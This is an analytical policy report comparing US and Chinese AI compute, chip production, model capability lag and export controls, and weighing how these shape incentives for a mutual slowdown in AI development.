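Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It measures compute in *H100-equivalents*, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips by dividing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about 7:1. The estimate relies on customs records and includes the chips China makes itself.

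Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives China half as much. It reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. This count leaves out smuggled chips, which make up a large part of what China has.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations. The first starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reported as smuggled in indictments and news stories, discounts the doubtful cases and scales up for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by what each might sell, which gives about 700,000. A ChinaTalk analyst had earlier estimated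 452,000, but that estimate and Epoch's both draw on the same 2024 think-tank study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Epoch's figures imply that China also had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, out of about 22 million worldwide. Adding the smuggled chips brings China's share to about 8 percent (7 to 13 percent across Epoch's range), which is close to the customs estimate. Customs records can also reveal some smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

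These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because little information about them is public. The US lead in usable compute is therefore probably smaller than 7:1, though nobody has a good estimate of how much smaller.

### Chips made each year

The gap in new chips is wider. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are weaker, its output would equal the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. At the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, the share is 6 percent.

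CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates Huawei's computing power at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, using assumptions meant to be generous to Huawei. CFR is an American think tank that wants to keep the export controls. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis counted 805,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025. Epoch's figure of 800,000 is almost the same, but Epoch takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis.

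Counting chip designers other than China's Huawei and America's Nvidia would hardly improve China's position. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

Huawei is held back partly by poor yields, meaning that too few of the chips made for it work. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* called yields poor at SMIC, the company that manufactures most of Huawei's chips. Defects are scattered across a silicon wafer, so a bigger chip is more likely to contain one. Epoch illustrates this with an assumed yield, not a measured one. If 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12 percent of AI chips measuring 800 would. By the same arithmetic, shrinking a chip from 665 to 400 square millimetres would raise the yield from 18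 to 35 percent. Huawei made roughly that reduction between its 2025 and 2026 designs, probably to improve yields.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. AI chips need *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese HBM. Another 430,000 will use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before American controls took effect or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 will use HBM smuggled in 2026. The remaining 750,000 will use slower memory. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

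If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Nvidia would produce almost 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Epoch expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly, which would cut Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times by 2028. But Nvidia's chips will improve too, raising its advantage per gigabyte to about 9 times, so it would still produce around 100 times as much compute. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

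In an optimistic scenario, Epoch projects that Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Forecasts that far out could easily be wrong.

### Why chip counts mislead

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, but its chips provide about 25 times as much total compute, so chip counts greatly understate the gap. Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 2 quadrillion for Huawei's Ascend 950.

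For some work, the H100-equivalent overstates the gap. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed. The better version of Huawei's Ascend 950 has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, but Epoch assumes it also sells for half the price ($20,000 versus $40,000), so the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, its output would be about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's in arithmetic but 1.4 percent in bandwidth.

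Huawei can also link more chips together. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system of 384 chips, each about a third as powerful as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's comparable system has 72 chips, so Huawei's has about 5.3 times as many chips and 1.8 times as much total computing power. Huawei plans to link 8,192 chips by the end of 2026, but in a system that size, data travelling between distant chips has to share connections and can be delayed. How well the system performs will depend a lot on its software.

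Measuring compute by electricity use understates the gap. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using Epoch's ownership data, puts China's share of AI compute at about 11 percent measured in gigawatts but only about 5 percent measured in operations per second. The rest of the world evidently gets about twice as much computing from each watt, so a treaty that capped power use would leave China with less compute than a rival at the same cap.

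### Training and everyday use

A country's total compute is a poor guide to how large a model it can train, because the chips have to work together and most of them are used for other things. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI compute is probably used outside the leading laboratories.

Individual data centres are a better, though still rough, guide to training. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. That was 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The world's largest site had about 80,000 in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Horinger was two years behind on this measure.

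Training also depends on software, where Nvidia has a long head start. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Running a finished model is easier. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training too.

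### How far behind Chinese models are

Several organisations have measured how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by finding how long ago an American model reached the same level. Many of the tests use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest of these have recently come from China.

| Measure | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
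| Epoch's general index, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| US government, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| US government, overall | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| US government, cyber | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| UK government, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| UK government, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK government, long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |

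The first two rows use Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Their averages cover different groups of models, so the drop from seven months to four doesn't prove that China is catching up.

The British figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and had it attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. AISI's main estimate is that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged further on the simulated attack, scoring below an American model that was seven months older and wasn't a leader in cyber skills even then. AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities. It also doesn't claim that open-weight models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two American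 models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, measured DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall lag at about eight months. AISI measured the same model's lag at five months on short cyber tasks, so the size of the lag depends on which tests are used.

### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap suggests

With a 5:1 compute ratio and fivefold yearly growth, the earlier lag formula puts the laggard one year behind. Epoch's newer figures give a longer lag. At a ratio of 7.2:1, the lag is about 26 months if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales have. It is about 20 months if compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's installed stock has since 2022 according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Horinger's two years falls between these results, but Chinese models trail by much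 less.

Part of the reason is that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. If both sides have these methods, the formula becomes

lag = ln(ratio) / ln(growth × efficiency),

where efficiency is the number by which the compute needed falls each year. If it falls to a third, the 26 months become about 12. But to bring the lag down to seven months, it would have to fall to about a twelfth every year, so efficiency alone probably isn't enough.

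The ratio between individual laboratories may also be more relevant than the national one. American compute is divided among several leading laboratories and many other users, so a Chinese company that concentrates its chips on one model faces a smaller gap. If the best American laboratory had three times the compute of its Chinese rival, the formula above would give six and a half months. This ratio is only illustrative, because Chinese laboratories rarely disclose how much compute they have.

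Followers also need fewer experiments. The leader has to try many ideas that fail, while a follower can read about the ones that worked or guess them from a finished product, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI released o1.

Distillation saves even more compute, because the trailing side can use the stronger model's outputs as worked examples without repeating most of the search that led to them.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, may show the limits of this approach. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published. But when AISI and CAISI tested it together, it was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain this. That would make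 sense if American companies' models block most advanced cyber requests, because a model trained on their answers would then have few good examples to learn from. But GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this pattern, because its lag on CAISI's tests was shorter in cyber than overall.

Some of the apparent closeness between American and Chinese models comes from the tests used to compare them. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a gap of only 2.7 percent between the two countries' best models in Stanford's index. When a test is easy enough for every leading model, the scores bunch together near the top. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on one set of mathematics problems, while the American model Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent. On PortBench, in which models rewrite programs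 in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview 80.1 percent. PortBench is private, so developers can't train on it, even by accident. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

Comparing release dates, as AISI and CAISI do, also understates China's lag. It measures the gap on the day a Chinese model comes out, and the gap then grows until the next Chinese release. It also misses the time between when a developer first has a model working and when it releases it. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases its own at once, the real lag is three months longer than the measured one.

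### What Chinese developers say about their compute

Chinese companies have given mixed accounts of how much the compute shortage limits them. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions on compute. Huawei sells those chips, so it has an incentive to make that claim. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. It also examines leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about Huawei's systems and DeepSeek's compute.

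Chinese developers' purchases are better evidence of the compute gap than their announcements. Epoch AI finds that they use more Chinese chips than before but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them, and in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* it expects that preference to last for several years, at least for training. The developers also pay grey-market prices for foreign chips, which they wouldn't do if they had plenty of good domestic ones.

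### Which gap matters for which limit

For a freeze on installed compute, the yearly supply of chips matters most. Huawei's 2026 output would increase China's end-of-2025 stock by about half, while Nvidia's would double the world's stock. Unless China can import many more chips, its share will keep shrinking, so a compute freeze would protect it from falling further behind. China would be in a similar position to Russia in 1899. A common cap would help China less than the laggard in the earlier example, which tripled its compute every year. If its compute grew by half each year, China would need about five years to reach the present American level.

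The gap in model capability is much smaller, at four to eight months. If a limit on capability stopped only the United States, China could catch up within a year. If it froze both countries at their current levels, China would give up a race in which it has stayed close and, by AISI's measure, has been gaining. Beijing could therefore reasonably welcome a freeze on chips and reject one on models, while Washington has reason to prefer the opposite.

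Limits on deployment depend more on memory bandwidth and the total number of chips, which determine how many copies of a model a country can run.

Any limit on compute would also need an agreed starting figure, but smuggled chips may make up roughly a third of China's compute. China would reveal their location to the United States if it declared them, and if it didn't, it would enter the agreement with a hidden reserve about half as large as its declared stock.

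## How export controls change each side's incentives

The United States restricts which chips companies may sell to China, which is why smugglers carry so many in. These *export controls* matter for any agreement on restraint because they affect both the size of the gap between the two countries and what each expects to happen if it loses.

### The rules since 2022

The Biden administration first restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay in the Cairo Review, calls those rules "sweeping, unilateral, extraterritorial" and says Washington wanted to slow China down. In January 2025 the same administration issued a framework that required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, but had not formally done so when the law firm Baker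 McKenzie published *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* in early 2026.

Trump has kept most of the 2022 restrictions, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), but he has repeatedly changed his policy on particular chips. Early in his second term, his administration banned the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and later let sales resume. Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI* reported that by November 2025 the H20 was the best chip Nvidia could offer China, and that companies selling weakened chips there had to give Washington 15 percent of the proceeds.

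A month later Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for such sales with case-by-case review. The rule sets limits on speed and memory bandwidth that admit the H200 but exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. An American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, the seller must show that American customers won't have to wait, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Chinese-owned companies outside China still face a presumption of refusal.

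The rule also caps shipments of each chip to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. This is a fixed 2:1 ratio, like the one in the earlier compute example, but it applies only to older chips. American companies can also buy Blackwell chips, so the gap in total compute can keep growing.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent advanced American chips abroad, from companies such as Megaspeed in Singapore. The Commerce Department then restricted this remote access. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent had pushed for action for months, but Trump's wish for good relations with Xi Jinping slowed it. The new rule came out hours before Trump and Bessent left for a summit with Xi in Shenzhen.

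Back in Washington, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. He also said the H200 would remain the most advanced chip available to Chinese buyers, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*, but Nvidia had announced that week that it was no longer shipping H200s to China. Congress may add further limits. In September, lawmakers were considering penalties for Chinese companies that copy American models without permission, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

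### A wider gap in chips than in models

Anthropic supports strict controls. In Senate testimony on its behalf, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

The controls have limited China's compute, but the gap between the two countries' models has barely changed. It has averaged seven months since 2023 on Epoch's index, and in December 2026 ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put it at six to seven months.

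ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies couldn't "draft" behind American ones, which includes using distillation, borrowed methods and smuggled chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* similarly argues that China couldn't keep up without American help, estimating that the United States has about 16 times as much AI compute.

Licensed sales could undo much of what the controls achieve. WFTV reported that a House committee found the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese-linked companies by May 2026. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so delivering all the approved chips would give China roughly as much compute as Huawei will produce in 2026. The approved chips would increase China's end-of-2025 stock of compute by almost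 half, and delivering all the chips requested would nearly triple it. Nvidia says it shipped only limited volumes before it stopped.

In the Roussel model, a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Supporters of controls tend to emphasise the effect on the leader, and critics the effect on the laggard.

### Chinese chips as a response

A Chinese chipmaker earns little if its customers can buy better American chips, so controls make it more profitable to produce chips in China. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026 and foreign companies' share to fall from 34 to 21 percent. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told The Korea Times that the 2022 controls may have surprised Beijing, but that China had since made "real progress" on a domestic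 supply chain.

Even 80 percent of that market isn't much compute, because Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's. The controls also cover chipmaking machines and advanced memory, so they make chip production in China harder as well as more profitable. So far, the controls seem to have given Chinese chipmakers more customers than they can supply.

The controls are unlikely to be the only cause of China's drive to make its own chips. China set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules. When the United States offered H200s, Beijing avoided them to develop its own sector, according to NDTV. Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, on the day the new policy came out, that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had complained that China was "rejecting" the chip.

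When the United States eased its export controls, the Chinese government took over protecting Huawei from competition with Nvidia. Critics can reply that Beijing decided because of the 2022 controls never to rely on American suppliers again, and that an offer to sell one older chip came too late to change its mind. Both explanations could be true, and in either case lifting the controls now probably wouldn't restore China's earlier dependence on American suppliers.

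Chinese companies seem more eager to use American chips than their government is to let them. They rented the chips abroad and bought them on the grey market while Beijing was discouraging legal purchases. Beijing's discouragement weakens one of the main arguments for selling older chips, which is that they keep Chinese developers tied to American hardware, because sales can do this only if Beijing lets its companies buy. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, made a version of this argument when he said that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

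### What Beijing can expect if it loses

Export controls also give China some idea of how the United States might treat it after winning the AI race. If the United States withholds chips when it is half a year ahead, it might withhold far more if it had superintelligence. Some American companies already withhold their models. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve any company majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever it operates, according to Chhabra.

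Beijing's *W*, the winner's advantage, is higher the more harshly it expects to be treated. The table gives the lowest *C* at which each state would match a pause in the Roussel model, with σ set to 0.1.

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 0.7, gap 0.1 | below 0 | 1.65 |
| *W* = 1, gap 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.79 |
| *W* = 0.7, gap 0.3 | below 0 | 2.45 |
| *W* = 1, gap 0.3 | below 0 | 3.93 |

If *C* is 2, the laggard would match a pause only in the top row, where the gap is small and the loser still gets something. Raising either *W* or the gap is enough to make it refuse. A leader that wants to keep a large lead could partly offset the effect of that lead by promising to share the benefits, but with a gap of 0.3, the laggard would still refuse at a *W* of 0.7 and *W* would have to fall to about 0.6.

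There is little direct evidence about what Beijing expects. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) describes a widely shared blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu feared a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else has to use much weaker versions, and he particularly didn't want Anthropic to control it. He expected AI to match his skills within a year, but wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". We can't infer what Chinese leaders think from one engineer's fear of American companies, and he didn't blame export controls for it. But we would expect a laggard with a high *W* to have this attitude.

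China would have reason to fear losing even without export controls, because an American military advantage would still be dangerous. The controls can only increase that fear, and nobody has measured by how much.

### Controls as something to trade

Washington can also offer to relax its controls in return for something it wants, as it did in 2025. On 29 September it extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by Chinese firms already on its lists, which by one estimate affected another 20,000 companies. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea a month later, the United States suspended the rule for a year in exchange for a one-year delay in Chinese limits on rare-earth exports, Bessent said, according to Reuters.

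So both governments treat at least some controls as negotiable. But the United States got minerals in that deal and a share of revenue for the H200, and neither involved any restraint in AI. In September 2026, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the United States had taken national security controls "off the table" in trade talks. China also gained several months of remote access to American chips while Trump was trying to improve relations, without promising anything about AI in return.

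An export control can't for long both protect the American lead and serve as a concession to offer Beijing, because Washington would have to give up the control to make the concession. The concession is also worth less when Beijing discourages its companies from buying the chips, or when Huawei can replace them.

Frequent policy changes also make American promises less valuable. A Chinese company that planned around the H20 in early 2025 would have lost its supply, and one with an approved order for H200s in late 2026 may never receive them. Beijing therefore has good reason to discount an offer of future chips, though chips already delivered would be worth more because Washington couldn't easily take them back.

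### Amodei's case for slowing down while ahead

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued for export controls since early 2025. After DeepSeek's success that January, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become "even more existentially important". He also told ChinaTalk that supporting controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about a race between an equally matched US and China.

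In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) turned this into a plan. He thinks slowing down by "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would give researchers time to greatly reduce the danger. Slowing down here means taking long enough over each model to make it safe, and he explicitly rules out a halt.

American companies can slow down only by the size of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei, who fears that Chinese developers would then run the risks American companies had avoided. If nothing went wrong, he fears, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

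Amodei therefore wants to make the lead "as large as possible". Under his proposals, the United States and its allies would stop selling China powerful chips and the machines to make them, and prevent smuggling, remote access and the theft of models (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He thinks this could widen the lead over the next three to five years. He also wants agreements with China, but only if inspectors can verify them or they are so limited that cheating wouldn't give either side a decisive military advantage. In November, he again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

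Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from weaker rivals, so the argument deserves a careful check. Part of the argument agrees with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes fewer risks the further ahead it is.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *f* of full speed, while the laggard continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by 1 − *f* months every month, so it lasts *L*/(1 − *f*) months. In that time the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in *fL*/(1 − *f*) months at full speed. The time it gains for safety work is the difference:

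*L*/(1 − *f*) − *fL*/(1 − *f*) = *L*.

A leader with a seven-month lead can delay its progress by a total of seven months before the laggard catches up, whether it stops completely or slows down a little for years. At half speed, for example, the leader takes 14 months to make seven months' progress, and by then the laggard has caught up.

Amodei's extra year or two therefore requires a lead of the same length, which is more than the United States has. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* proposes closing loopholes in the controls to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be just enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) considers that far too short, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China however good its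 controls are.

A laggard that depends on copying would slow down when the leader does, so the leader would gain more time than in the calculation, which keeps the laggard at full speed. If the leader slows to a fraction *f* of its former speed and the laggard to a fraction *g*, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(*g* − *f*) months, and the time gained is (1 − *f*)*L*/(*g* − *f*). With a seven-month lead, a leader at half speed and a laggard at three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 28 months and the leader gains 14 extra months instead of seven.

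ChinaTalk concludes from this kind of dependence that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. If distillation and similar methods save China six months, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from. Limiting American compute would shrink the lead more, but might not eliminate it. If, as in an earlier example, compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, halving American compute once would set the United States back about four months.

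If ChinaTalk is right, controls on copying and remote access help Amodei's plan both by increasing America's lead and by making China slow down when America does. But it is hard to know how much Chinese progress depends on following America, and a trailing country with no leader to follow might get better at inventing things itself.

### Whether controls give China a reason to refuse

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei hasn't considered how Beijing would view an overwhelming American lead. He thinks Beijing could see a "closing window", and cites a 2025 report warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI. This is the commitment problem again, because the leader is offering to slow down while working to weaken the laggard.

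In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Falcucci accepts that the case for export controls may be sound. But he objects to opening a proposed partnership with them and with descriptions of the partner as a "grave danger". He would start with what both countries stand to lose. China's Foreign Ministry did complain of fearmongering in response to Amodei's essay, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

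In the Roussel model, Amodei's plan can reduce the danger even if China refuses to take part. With *C* at 2, both states race when the gap is 0.1, but only the laggard races when it widens to 0.3. Since the laggard wins 18 percent of the time, the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 percent to just under 3 percent. An agreement that both states kept would reduce it to zero. But the model leaves out war and sabotage, which Bauschard fears most, and a few percentage points of extra risk from either would cancel much of the benefit.

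The diplomatic record only partly supports the critics. Xi regularly raised export controls with President Biden, but neither government mentioned them in its account of the September 2026 summit, where they launched a dialogue on AI risks. The remote-access rule didn't stop the Shenzhen meeting two months later. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed there that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by advanced AI. So China will talk and accept narrow commitments while the controls remain in place. It hasn't agreed to slow its AI development, but the United States hasn't offered to slow its own in return, so nobody knows whether the controls would make China refuse such an offer.

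The record also raises a problem for Amodei's argument. The United States has been ahead throughout the period of controls, and its government has treated the lead as a reason to hurry. 80,000 Hours quotes Sacks as saying that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". According to Kumari, Trump has rejected calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A bigger lead would make caution easier, but American companies would still be racing one another, and the government might use the lead to pull further ahead.

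### Evidence that would decide between them

The November 2026 rule is the first good test of Amodei's argument. If remote access and distillation explain why China has kept up, closing those routes should widen the gap in models from six or seven months towards ChinaTalk's 13 or 14. If the gap doesn't widen through 2027 despite serious enforcement, controls can't provide the lead that his plan requires.

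The best evidence for the claim that export controls drive China towards self-sufficiency would be how China responds when the United States relaxes them. China largely turned down the H200, but that was an older chip with many conditions attached. If China also turned down an unrestricted supply of current chips, its chip programme would clearly no longer depend on US policy.

It is harder to find out whether controls make China refuse restraint, because someone would have to make China a serious offer. Lifland wants the United States to pause first and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China rejected a verifiable limit on both countries while the controls were in force, but accepted the same limit once the United States relaxed them, the critics would be right. If China refused both times, the controls would not be the main obstacle.

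## Where China leads, and what a divided lead does to bargaining

The United States leads China in compute and in the quality of its best models, but AI also depends on electricity, materials, researchers and customers, and China is ahead in several of these. When each state leads in some areas and trails in others, each can offer concessions as well as demand them.

### Where China is ahead

China had 4,160 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, 10.9 percent more than a year earlier, according to *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (WAM, 2026). That is an increase of about 409 gigawatts. AI data centres have a total capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford's yearly AI survey. About three-quarters of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time.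 The average Chinese plant also ran for 214 fewer hours in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, so output grew much more slowly than capacity.

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). In 2024, they installed 295,000, while American factories installed 34,200, according to The Next Web (2026). But the United States still has more robots per worker than China, according to The Robot Report.

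China's strongest position is in minerals. Rare earths are 17 metals whose most valuable use is in powerful magnets for cars, wind turbines, missiles and data centres. In 2024, China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). In 2025, China also produced 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which goes into semiconductors, and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to American government estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

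Sources disagree on whether China or the United States has more AI talent. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, while Stanford HAI finds that the United States still has more AI talent than any other country. Stanford counts developers as well as researchers, which may explain part of the difference. The trend favours China. Half of the researchers who presented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

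Researchers can also move from one country to the other. DeepSeek's papers list 80 researchers with some American affiliation, and Johnston and Zegart (2026) found in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* that most of them now work in China.

China has also made the strongest recent open-weight models, and a free model only 4 to 7 months behind the frontier can win users in countries that can't afford the best. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng says these countries may decide the competition and urges China to win them over with open technology and low prices.

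China's lead in adoption is less clear. According to a Microsoft estimate reported by CSIS, China has more AI users than the United States, but a smaller share of its people use AI. Neither country leads the world by that share. Lynch ranks the United States 24th, with 28.3 percent of its population using generative AI, compared with 61 percent in Singapore. Robot installations are better evidence that China is ahead in industry, although a robot on an assembly line may not use much AI.

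### Where the United States is ahead

The United States has about seven times China's compute, and its best models are about seven months ahead. It also has far more private investment in AI, with $285.9 billion in 2025 compared with China's $12.4 billion, according to Lynch. Those figures leave out the Chinese government's investment funds, which put an estimated $912 billion into all industries between 2000 and 2023. Including the funds wouldn't close the gap, because they averaged $38 billion a year and only part of that went to AI.

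The best available figure for cloud services, which rent out computing power, is the number of data centres. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to The Next Web.

The American lead in chips also depends on allies, because companies in Taiwan and South Korea make many of the most important parts. When Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026, South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* (2026).

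### Which advantages can make up for which weaknesses

Cheap power can make up for inefficient chips. By the ownership estimates given earlier, China has about 5 percent of the world's AI compute but uses 11 percent of the power that AI compute consumes, which would be about 3.3 gigawatts. To match the rest of the world's compute with chips no better than its present ones, China would need 19 times as much power, or about 62 gigawatts. That is less than a sixth of the generating capacity it added in a year. Even allowing for the hours when solar and wind plants produce nothing, China could probably supply the power.

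China can use electricity to compensate for the lower quality of its chips, but not for the shortage of them. The rest of the world has about 21 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei will make 880,000 in 2026. At that rate, Huawei would need more than twenty years to make as many.

Good researchers can partly make up for a lack of compute, but only while their methods stay secret. Chinese companies that publish their models and methods give that advantage away.

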